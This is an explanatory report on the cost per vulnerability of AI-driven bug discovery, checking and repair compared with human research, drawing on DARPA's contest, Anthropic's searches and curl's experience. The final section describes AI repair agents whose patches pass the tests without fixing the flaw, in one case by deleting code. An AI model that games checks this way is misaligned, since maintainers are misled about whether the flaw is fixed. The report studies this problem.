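# Is AI vulnerability discovery and repair now cheaper per bug than human research?

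## What "cost per bug" can mean

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm. Until recently, skilled people did nearly all the work of finding such flaws, with help from automated tools, and organisations paid them in salaries, fees or rewards. Systems built on large language models now do a growing part of that work, and several of their makers publish what it costs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for such systems and wrote in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that they produce useful bug reports and patches "for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods". AI laboratories and companies that sell AI testing make similar comparisons.

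Many of the people who receive vulnerability reports think the comparison leaves things out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, describes AI-generated reports as "easy to generate, hard to process" in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Kara Sprague runs HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with freelance researchers. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) argues that people who all hunt with the same models share the same blind spots. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, accept that AI has made it cheap to produce suspected bugs, but find that the published numbers are not enough to work out what a usable result costs.

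### From suspicion to shipped fix

The work starts with a candidate report, which is an unchecked claim by a person or a tool that a vulnerability may exist. Fuzzing, an older automated way of producing candidates, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) traces the technique to Miller and colleagues in 1990. A language model can instead read the source code and reason about what might go wrong in it. To do more than comment on code, it needs an agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, context and a loop in which to work.

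*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a fairly simple harness to look for zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The harness places the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and a short prompt asks the model to find a security vulnerability. The model ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Many copies then work in parallel, each on a different file, so they are less likely to all find the same flaw. Each copy reads code, runs the program to test its guesses, and ends with either nothing or a report. The report includes a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers the flaw, showing that it is real. A final copy of the model screens out trivial reports. The search cost is everything the operator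 pays for these steps, including the runs that find nothing.

Somebody then has to triage the candidates, which means checking, de-duplicating and ranking them. Some turn out to be false positives, which describe no real vulnerability. Others become confirmed vulnerabilities once the maintainers or an independent check accept them as real security flaws. Some finders pay for triage themselves. Anthropic hired outside professionals to validate reports by hand before sending them on. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft also did the sorting themselves, turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A finder who forwards raw output leaves this work to the maintainers, who in open source are often volunteers.

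After a bug is confirmed, the costs fall increasingly on people other than the finder. CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between finders and software makers, says in its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that the vendor prioritises the report and prepares the patch, and the people who run the software install it. Writing the patch may be the smaller part of the cost. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) attributes the expense to finding out what else a change might break, adapting it for older supported versions, and fitting it into release schedules and customers' upgrade cycles. Sistany bases this on a list of the tasks involved and knows of no published cost breakdown that would settle it.

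A bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, divides the cost in another way. The hunter puts in the time or pays the model fees up front, and earns the reward only if the report is valid and nobody else reported the bug first. The organisation pays for the rewards and for reviewing the reports that don't earn one.

### Adding up the bill

Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost of a campaign into five parts: generating candidates, validating them, proving their impact, preparing a repair package (tests, a patch and the reasons for it), and the maintainers' triage and release work. The authors call this workflow accounting and make no attempt to model supply and demand. For the cost of a confirmed vulnerability, before any repair, their formula is:

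**cost per confirmed vulnerability = (generation + validation) ÷ (candidates × share that are real)**

The validation term is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours needed to check each one and the checker's hourly cost. False candidates therefore add to the validation term but not to the repair terms.

An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose an AI system generates 100 candidates at $10 each. Each takes an hour to check, at $150 an hour, and 20 prove real. Suppose too that repair, review and release take six hours per flaw at the same rate. The same campaign then yields any of these figures:

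| Costs counted | Divided by | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Generation: $1,000 | 100 candidates | $10 |
| Generation: $1,000 | 20 confirmed vulnerabilities | $50 |
| Generation and checking: $16,000 | 20 confirmed vulnerabilities | $800 |
| Generation, checking and repair of all 20: $34,000 | 20 repaired vulnerabilities | $1,700 |
| Generation, checking and repair of only 12: $26,800 | 12 repaired vulnerabilities | $2,233 |

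If the model were free, the cost per real flaw would fall only from $800 to $750. If twice as many candidates were real, it would fall to $400. A cheaper model can raise the total cost if it produces more false positives, as Pesoli and colleagues point out. For example, if a model costs $1 per candidate but only 10 in 100 candidates are real, the search cost per real flaw is $10, a fifth of the original, but the cost including checking is $1,510, nearly double.

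Triage can cost far more than the scan that produces the findings. Contrast Security, a security vendor with an interest in the answer, describes an AI scan that cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. The company estimates that triage would cost about $128,000, some 400 times the price of the scan, assuming half an hour per finding at $72 an hour. Good evidence attached to a report can shorten that time. Memory errors are easier to confirm because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs, so a crash on a supplied input is strong evidence that the bug exists. Access-control mistakes have no such detector, so someone has to know what the application was supposed to allow.

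The word "bug" is also ambiguous. Many bugs are real defects with no security consequence, so the share of reports that count as real depends on whether one is counting defects or vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports on the Firefox browser from an earlier model, and Carlini and colleagues state that every one was a true positive. Pesoli and colleagues, working from Anthropic's own account of the same collaboration, count 22 vulnerabilities among the 112, or 19.6%. Both statements can be correct, since the first concerns defects and the second security flaws. The campaign's cost per bug would then be about a fifth of its cost per vulnerability.

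The table's last row points to a gap in the model. When Pesoli and colleagues extend their formula to accepted fixes, they add repair and triage costs but still divide by all confirmed vulnerabilities, as if each one led to a fix. Sistany writes about flaws that don't fit this assumption because an organisation confirmed them and then decided to ship anyway. Organisations tend to make the cheap fixes first, so the remaining flaws are more often in a product's basic design, and some are very valuable to an attacker. An organisation that stops after the easy repairs will report a low cost per fix partly because it left the expensive ones undone.

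### The average bug and the next one

All these figures are averages over a campaign, so they at least include the cost of failed runs. In Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

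Someone deciding whether to keep searching needs the marginal cost, the cost of finding the next vulnerability, which can be far higher than the average. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, measured this effect in campaigns on almost three hundred open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines finds the already known bugs in half the time, but finding one new bug within the same day may take twice as many machines. At that rate, if a group of machines finds ten bugs in a day, the eleventh costs as much as the first ten together, or ten times their average.

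Human searchers also face diminishing returns, but apparently more slowly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the falling rate of discovery as a power law with a parameter, alpha, that reflects how much harder each vulnerability is to find than the one before. Simple fuzzing gave values of 2 to 4 on various programs, while the crowd reporting to a bug bounty programme had a value of about 0.4. So a machine can be far cheaper on average over the first batch of flaws and still be the more expensive way to find the next one, once it has exhausted what its method can reach. Those measurements predate today's language-model agents, and where agents fall between a fuzzer and a crowd is an open question that matters a great deal to the cost comparison. At least one seller, Xint, has announced an analysis of the cost of each additional bug and the human effort of triage, in a webinar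 called *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*

### Whose cost, and whose price

The figure for human research is usually a price, most often a bounty. A price is what a buyer will pay, which Pesoli and colleagues say depends not only on production cost but also on usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk, and available substitutes. Ellis (2026) goes further in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, holding that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price, only an expected payoff for a specific buyer. Ellis founded Bugcrowd, another bounty platform.

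Cost and price can differ greatly. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek notes that asking a leading model for a vulnerability costs pennies, while brokers pay up to $9 million for a working chain of exploits against a modern smartphone. Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells AI-driven security testing, takes the high prices as proof that discovery is not becoming a commodity. They are weaker evidence than that, because the broker is buying a reliable and exclusive break-in, and the underlying flaw is only one part of it. The price could stay high even if flaws became much cheaper to find. For the same reason, dividing a broker's price or a bounty by an AI system's search cost does not show how much AI saves. A bounty does not measure the researcher's costs either, since it does not pay directly for failed searches.

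What one finder spends per bug can also be less than what everyone spends on it. Suppose two people run the invented campaign above on the same code and report the same 20 real flaws. Each can truthfully report a search cost of $50 per vulnerability, but together they have spent $100 on each distinct one, and the maintainers have received every report twice. This is no longer unusual, and Stenberg lists duplicates from people running the same tools among curl's problems.

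Economic models of bug bounties have tended to leave out the vendor's cost of processing reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds this cost to a 2024 model that counted only successful discoveries. It also adds a cost to researchers of meeting platform rules, such as a compulsory proof of concept. In the model, the rules reduce the vendor's triage costs but drive some capable researchers away. Attackers are not subject to the rules, so they find more flaws first, and the expected damage from breaches rises. If the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged, the rules benefit the vendor only when the triage burden is heavy enough. The model describes a stylised market and does not estimate costs for any real programme.

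A low cost per bug can still mean a poor return. Sistany recalls that Eric Rescorla asked in 2004 whether finding security holes is worthwhile at all. Removing one flaw from a program full of them hardly makes it safer, and finding a flaw that somebody else was about to report gains little.

Whether AI is cheaper per bug in the sense that matters for security depends on the full cost of both AI and human research, including search, failed runs, checking, repair, review and release, regardless of who pays. The comparison should be per confirmed and repaired vulnerability, with similar severity and in code that has been searched about equally well. Average cost is enough to judge a finished campaign, but deciding where to spend the next dollar requires the marginal cost. Prices are relevant to a buyer's decisions, for instance whether a company should pay for a scan or raise its bounties, but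 the company also has to add its own cost of handling the reports it receives.

Few published figures give a cost per vulnerability. DARPA's best-known figure, about $152, is an average per successful task, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts demonstrating a flaw and patching it as separate kinds of success. Trail of Bits (2025), the firm that came second in the contest, reports its own cost as $181 per competition point.

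## What it costs AI systems to find a vulnerability

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge provides the best-documented search costs for AI systems, because the organisers planted most of the flaws and metered each team's spending. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven fully automatic systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source projects written in C and Java. Each team could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Together the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43.

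They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which 11 were patched. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest based on its database and the teams' source code, counts 25, of which 12 were patched. Fourteen of those 25 are stack overflows or out-of-memory failures in Java programs, which can crash a service but rarely give an attacker anything more.

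Early reports put the number of planted flaws at 70, the total that Carney, the contest's programme manager, gave in the awards presentation, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later corrected it to 63 after the competition administrator reviewed the count, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The correction doesn't affect the cost figures, which depend on how many flaws the teams found.

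Carney put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and the cost per successful task at about $152. A success could be a proof that a vulnerability exists, a patch, a correct verdict on an incoming security alert, or a bundle linking items about the same flaw. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, which is hard to reconcile with 54 planted flaws, even with seven teams finding many of the same ones.

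Zhang and colleagues list each team's submissions, excluding duplicates, and the share that were correct. Multiplying the two gives about 200 proofs, 100 patches, just under 40 verdicts and 91 bundles, or roughly 430 distinct successes at about $830 each. The $152 figure therefore seems to count repeated proofs of the same flaw. This is an inference, because DARPA's announcement and slides don't show the calculation, but it is consistent with the 2,519 proofs the teams submitted and with the rules, which did not penalise valid duplicates for inaccuracy. One system, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed. If the total includes those, about half the successes behind the $152 concern one planted bug.

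The same data give a cost per distinct flaw and per correct patch for each team:

| Team | Spending | Flaws proved | Cost per flaw | Correct patches | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | $2,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | $1,400 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | $900 | 20 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | $2,700 | 14 | $5,400 |
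| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | $2,100 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | $1,000 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

Both cost columns divide the team's total spending, so adding them together would count the same money twice. The cost per flaw somewhat overstates the cost of finding one, because the total also includes patching.

Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug reached about the same cost per flaw, though Theori built its system around language-model agents and 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing, spending only $1,100 on language models. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission system ruined its patching score. Only 62% of Theori's distinct proofs and 32% of its distinct patches were correct, and its low figure doesn't include the work somebody would have to do in ordinary use to weed out the rest. Reliability also affects the comparison, because the systems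 from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped producing output partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept running and spending money to the end.

The seven teams' combined cost was about $6,600 per distinct planted flaw, or $5,000 counting DARPA's 18 unplanted ones. Because all seven searched the same code, the individual teams' costs are a better guide for someone running a single system. These range from roughly $900 to $2,700 per flaw, excluding Lacrosse.

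These figures exclude development costs. According to Trail of Bits, each finalist received $2 million to refine its system in the year before the final, or $14 million in all. Spread over the 54 planted flaws, that would add about $260,000 to each. But the teams have released their systems as open source, so the development cost per flaw falls as people use them to find more. The figures also exclude $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams and the organisers' work preparing the projects. That work made the search easier by giving the systems fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs to a chosen part of the code, and, for nearly half of the planted flaws, the recent code change that contained the flaw.

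Ordinary fuzzing could have found many of the same flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran a standard parallel fuzzer on the contest's code, it found 34 of the 63 in at least one of three attempts. It did much better in C (30 of 40) than in Java (4 of 23). The whole test took 8,906 hours of processor time, or about $450 at an assumed five cents an hour, which is $13 per flaw found. The comparison favours the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on the harnesses that led to a flaw. The organisers had also deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching rather than discovery. Even so, the case for paying for language models in this contest rests mainly on the 22 flaws that the teams found and the fuzzer missed. Many of those required an input that had a complicated format or met a logical condition that random changes would almost never satisfy.

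The finalists have since moved on to live software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and that DARPA had paid them $830,000 in extra prizes. Those prizes average $10,000 per vulnerability, but the teams' own costs could be much higher or lower.

### Searching live software

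In live software nobody knows how many flaws there are, and a search may find none. An early experiment shows how the costs add up. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, tested OpenAI's model o3 on ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. Heelan had already found a vulnerability there by hand. The first test gave the model about 3,300 lines of code containing that flaw, with the same prompt, 100 times. Eight runs found it, 66 reported no bug, and there were 28 false positives. (These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

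The second test used about 12,000 lines of code and was also run 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw, but another report described a similar vulnerability that was new to Heelan. Heelan puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50.

Heelan does not report a total cost, but the second test sent the model about 10 million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. At o3's list price at the time, $10 per million, this input cost about $100, and the model's answers cost extra. Checking 50 false reports would cost $1,800 at the $36 per report that Contrast Security assumes. Neither sum includes Heelan's expert work in choosing the module, assembling the relevant code and telling the model what type of memory error to look for. Recognising the one new report that mattered also took expertise.

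A year later, Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview needed much less guidance. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20 each on average and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 36 to 60, each finding cost roughly $330 to $560. Some may not count as vulnerabilities once the maintainers have looked at them.

Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues report that the runs found several important vulnerabilities, along with many others. By April 2026, FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them in a release, for a search cost of about $3,300 per fixed flaw. That figure will fall as more fixes ship. Other researchers had already tested both projects heavily, so these costs are for targets that are harder than most.

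Anthropic then gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. After one month, Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Even if the partners had used all the credits by then, they would have spent less than $10,000 in credits per vulnerability. The actual figure is probably far lower, though it excludes the partners' staff time.

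It is harder to say how much of this success came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds that Mythos is clearly better at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. Across 21 notable organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 baseline by 262%. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in discovery lies more in producing fewer false positives and judging severity better. Those improvements mostly save money on checking.

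A fairer comparison between models would give them all the same code and harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* with 24 combinations of model and agent software. Their target was a production system that routes requests to language models, and its vulnerabilities were not public at the time. The harness first used simple pattern-matching to select about 150 suspicious files. An agent then investigated each file, and the same model re-checked its findings in a separate session. The researchers merged duplicates, reviewed the source code independently and tested the remaining findings with proofs of concept. Two scans with each combination found 265 distinct confirmed vulnerabilities in total.

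The costs are far below those of the earlier searches. This selection covers the extremes of both price and accuracy:

| Model | Vulnerabilities per scan | False reports | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
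| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 |

A model's price was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities it found. GPT-5.6 Luna found more than twice as many per scan as Gemini-3.5-Flash, at about one twenty-fifth of the cost per vulnerability. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 distinct vulnerabilities in its two scans. About 38 turned up in only one model's scans, counting those that only GLM-5.3 found. Based on the published averages, all 48 scans cost about $2,600, or about $10 per distinct vulnerability. The equivalent figure for DARPA's final was $6,600.

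The 38 vulnerabilities that only one model found make up 14% of the total, so anyone who wants near-complete coverage has to pay for several models. That is easy to afford at these prices, but checking the reports is harder to afford. If checking again costs $36 per report, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about $39 per real vulnerability, against $55 for Minimax-M3. Minimax-M3 is cheaper to run, but DeepSeek V4 Pro has a low false-report rate.

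These costs look lower than they would elsewhere for several reasons. Finding 265 vulnerabilities from about 150 suspicious files suggests that few people had searched this code as thoroughly as OpenBSD's. A "confirmed" finding is one that passed Galea Curmi and Wilde's own review, which may be more generous than the maintainers'. They acknowledge that models usually overstate severity and that maintainers may treat some findings as acceptable risks. Some of the costs are also estimates from list prices, because one model was free during testing.

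Google's Big Sleep project gave a model a debugger and a code browser, and found a memory flaw in SQLite that extensive fuzzing had missed. Google has also used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and this turned up a decades-old bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. There seems to be no public figure for what either effort costs per vulnerability, including failed runs, so they are hard to compare with other systems on cost.

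### Falling prices and harder bugs

The cost of finding a given flaw can fall quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports tests of seven generally available models on one critical vulnerability in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An early attempt took 25 hours and cost $350 but did not find the flaw. Models still could not find it in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint is the commercial product of Theori, the team that placed third in the contest.

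Finding a known flaw again is easier than an open search, even if, as Xint reports, the flaw was absent from the models' training data, because the testers knew that a flaw existed, which program contained it, and when to stop. The $4 figure is therefore more comparable to Anthropic's $50 run on OpenBSD than to the $20,000 campaign that included that run. The fall from $43 to $4 is still informative because it compares like with like, but it concerns a single flaw.

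Böhme and Falk's work on fuzzing suggests that cheaper runs may not make discoveries equally cheap. If each additional bug takes twice as much computing as the last, a tenfold fall in price pays for only about three more bugs on the same budget, because three doublings multiply the cost by eight. Costs may rise less steeply for language models. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, one scan with GLM-5.3 cost about $105 and found 121 vulnerabilities on average. A second scan brought the total to 160, so the extra 39 cost about $2.70 each, three times the average for a single scan. The cost per vulnerability rose, but doubling the budget still found far more than one extra bug, in a codebase that had plenty left to find.

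A better model can make the same search cheaper, and it can also find flaws that earlier tools would have missed at almost any price, as the contest systems did with the 22 that the fuzzer missed. This opens up a new supply of fairly easy finds, but curl's experience suggests that this supply runs down too. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code, and Epoch AI reports that the model found one low-severity vulnerability, along with four false positives.

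## What it costs to check and repair what AI finds

When a model can find a vulnerability for a few dollars, most of the remaining cost is human work. Many maintainers and security companies conclude that cheap search moves the cost of a vulnerability to checking and repair. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, write that discovery has improved by an order of magnitude while repair has not. They support the claim about discovery with figures, such as the share of planted flaws found in DARPA's contest, which rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final. They give no figures for how fast organisations repair flaws, and their employer, HackerOne, sells help with the backlog.

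The argument rests on three claims: an expert has to check what a model reports, checking is not getting cheaper as fast as searching, and the people who check often didn't run the search. The first claim still holds almost everywhere. Whether the other two hold depends on how much evidence comes with a report and who is searching.

### Checking the reports

Anthropic's early-2026 search of Firefox shows how much checking can add to the cost of finding vulnerabilities with AI. Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and the search produced 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. That is about five reports to check for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, by someone who costs $100 to $250 an hour. On those assumptions, checking costs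 $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Anthropic's account doesn't give the model bill, so they assume $5,000 to $20,000, which would put the cost of search at $227 to $909 per vulnerability.

Pesoli and colleagues offer this as a sensitivity check, not a measurement. It also attributes the time spent on all 112 reports to the 22 vulnerabilities. If the other 90 were real defects, as Anthropic states, some of that time went to fixing ordinary bugs.

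Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security took three days to build a system that reads a WordPress plugin's source code, sets up a test site and tries out each suspected flaw in a browser. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, the system found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning, for about $20 of model use each. People then spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each one. At $100 to $250 an hour, verification costs $50 to $250 per flaw, or 2.5 to 12.5 times as much as the search. Verifying 300 flaws takes 150 to 300 hours, two to four times as long as the scan.

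The $20 estimate may be too high. The system used about 222 million tokens, so 300 flaws at $20 each implies $27 per million tokens. Even Opus 4.6, a fairly expensive model, cost less, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The price also reflects weak code. Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that WordPress plugins vary widely in quality and that finding flaws in other software might not be as cheap.

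Automatic proofs can save much of the time people would spend checking false reports. In the WordPress project, testing each finding on a live site eliminated more than 80% of the false positives before anyone looked at them. But a person still spent half an hour or more on each real flaw, and Yu called this human review the main bottleneck. Some flaws are also hard to prove automatically, because the test needs a working payment account or a code sent to a phone, or because only a person can say whether a feature is intentional.

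Mozilla's later work is the strongest evidence that better models and better proofs can make checking manageable. Its engineers connected Claude Mythos Preview to Firefox's existing fuzzing system. The combined pipeline generated test cases, ran them on many temporary machines and discarded issues Mozilla already knew about. For Firefox 150, Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 security bugs (180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low), twelve times as many as the earlier search produced. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. It probably could not have reached those numbers if each bug had still come with four rejected reports and hours of manual work. But Mozilla had advantages that few projects share, including paid security staff and years of investment in testing, and the full cost should include the cost of the pipeline.

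Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings in open-source software and judged 94.2% of them valid. With the hours and wages that Pesoli and colleagues assume, checking would cost $53 to $531 per valid finding, about a fifth of the Firefox figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's valid findings include duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, while the Firefox figure counts only accepted vulnerabilities.

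### Who pays for the checking

Mozilla ran the later Firefox search itself, so it could decide how many findings its staff had time for. Most open-source projects can't do that, because strangers send them the reports. At curl, poor AI-generated reports became so common that Daniel Stenberg's team stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg told a Swedish electronics site that the aim was "to brake the flood in order not to drown". But Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, notes that Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In a February talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg said that language models sometimes find flaws other tools have missed.

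curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* lists what the project had needed from a platform: keeping reports private, tracking each reporter's record, and publicly marking bad reports as invalid.

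By spring the poor reports had disappeared, and Stenberg was now complaining about the number of good ones. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that he credited better tools for the change. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same pattern. In April Stenberg was spending hours a day on what Willison (2026) quotes as a "plain security report tsunami". By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was working more than ever before, and Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes him as saying that this had begun to worry his wife.

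Even good reports often fail to describe a vulnerability. In the April 11 issue of *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg counted seven new reports, of which the team confirmed one. Others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Over a longer period the confirmed share was about 15% to 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. The same assumptions about hours and wages then give these checking costs:

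| Case | Share accepted | Time per report | Checking cost per accepted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | 19.6% | 0.5–2 hours (assumed) | $255–$2,545 |
| curl, spring 2026 | 15–16% | 0.5–2 hours (assumed) | about $320–$3,200 |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | 94.2%, by a looser standard | 0.5–2 hours (assumed) | $53–$531 |
| WordPress plugins | not given | 0.5–1 hour (reported) | $50–$250 |

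curl's confirmed share had *returned* to 15% or 16%, which was its level before the flood of poor reports. So if a report takes as long to check as it used to, checking costs curl about as much per confirmed vulnerability as it did when people found the flaws unaided. The total has multiplied because there are far more reports, and far more real flaws among them. Stenberg's experience is therefore good evidence that AI has raised the maintainers' bill, but weaker evidence that it has raised their cost per bug.

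It matters more that the extra flaws are mostly minor, because even when most findings are correct, they can take a maintainer more work than they are worth. The last serious vulnerability in curl dates from October 2023, and every one found since has been of low or medium severity. The one vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in curl was minor too. Of its other four findings, three were false positives and one was "just a bug", according to Stenberg's post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), which Tsai quotes. In June Stenberg described another AI effort in which 41 of 45 findings were real problems. Most were trivial and nobody had ever run into them in use, eleven were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg was thinking of withdrawing from the effort.

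Pressure from reports can also lead to repairs that do little for security. SRLabs describes a proposal to replace a function in OpenSC, a smart-card library, because automated tools flagged it. One observer thought the aim was to reduce the number of reports and doubted that the maintainers believed the change made the code much safer.

Bug bounty platforms have responded by putting more of the burden on finders. Oyama and colleagues describe several of the new rules. Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who send weak reports in bulk. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports is paid. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. GitHub's programme requires a working demonstration, and the Node.js programme turns away researchers with no track record.

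Such rules can also block useful reports. GitGuardian, which looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported exposed private keys and earned nothing because the reviewers wanted proof that would have amounted to an actual attack. In Oyama and colleagues' model, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9 under one set of assumed values. At those values, a vendor that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the rules, since it could discourage reports more cheaply by paying less.

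Cheap search does not have to shift the cost of checking and repair to maintainers. Anthropic pays six outside firms to check findings, and Mozilla paid for both search and repair. But both organisations are well funded and chose to pay, whereas someone who scans curl with a $20 subscription and forwards the results has no comparable expense.

### Whether the patches are right

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI can also write the fix, using the 63 flaws that the organisers planted for DARPA's final. They gave two fairly simple repair agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, an input that triggered each flaw and the resulting crash log. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and made three runs per flaw. Automatic tests then checked whether the patched program compiled, no longer crashed on that input and still passed its functional tests.

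Claude Code produced patches that passed every test for 53 of the flaws, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of those (38%). For MultiRetrieval, they found none for 26 of 57 (46%). Zhang and colleagues put the model cost at $341 for both agents together, while the review took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week and the same hourly rates as before, the review would cost $8,000 to $20,000. Together the agents correctly fixed 36 distinct flaws, so each correct fix cost about $9 in model use and $220 to $560 in human review. A maintainer who knows the code might review faster than a researcher, but would also have to release the fix.

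The faulty patches show why the review took so long. Many stopped the crash where it appeared but left the mistake that caused it. One introduced a memory leak by removing a call that frees memory, and another made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Functional tests missed these changes because nobody had written a test for them.

The contest's finalists had more elaborate systems, and some did better. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the program again afterwards, or use a model to critique the patch. One patch can also fix several flaws, which can make the cost per repaired flaw lower than the cost per patch. For example, five of the planted flaws were the same mistake repeated within one long function, and some systems fixed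 all five with a single patch.

Newer models still make the same kind of error. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. They chose flaws whose cause lay outside the chain of functions in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the right place to repair just by reading the report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code to keep agents from repeating fixes they had seen in training. On an older test, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the developers' own.

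On average, 83.1% of the AI agents' patches stopped the original proof of concept from working, but the agents correctly solved only 45.3% of the tasks. Judging patches by the proof of concept alone therefore overstates the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The most accurate agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly solved 59.2% of the tasks. In one failure, an agent stopped an overflow in a network-monitoring tool by deleting the code that read details of encrypted connections.

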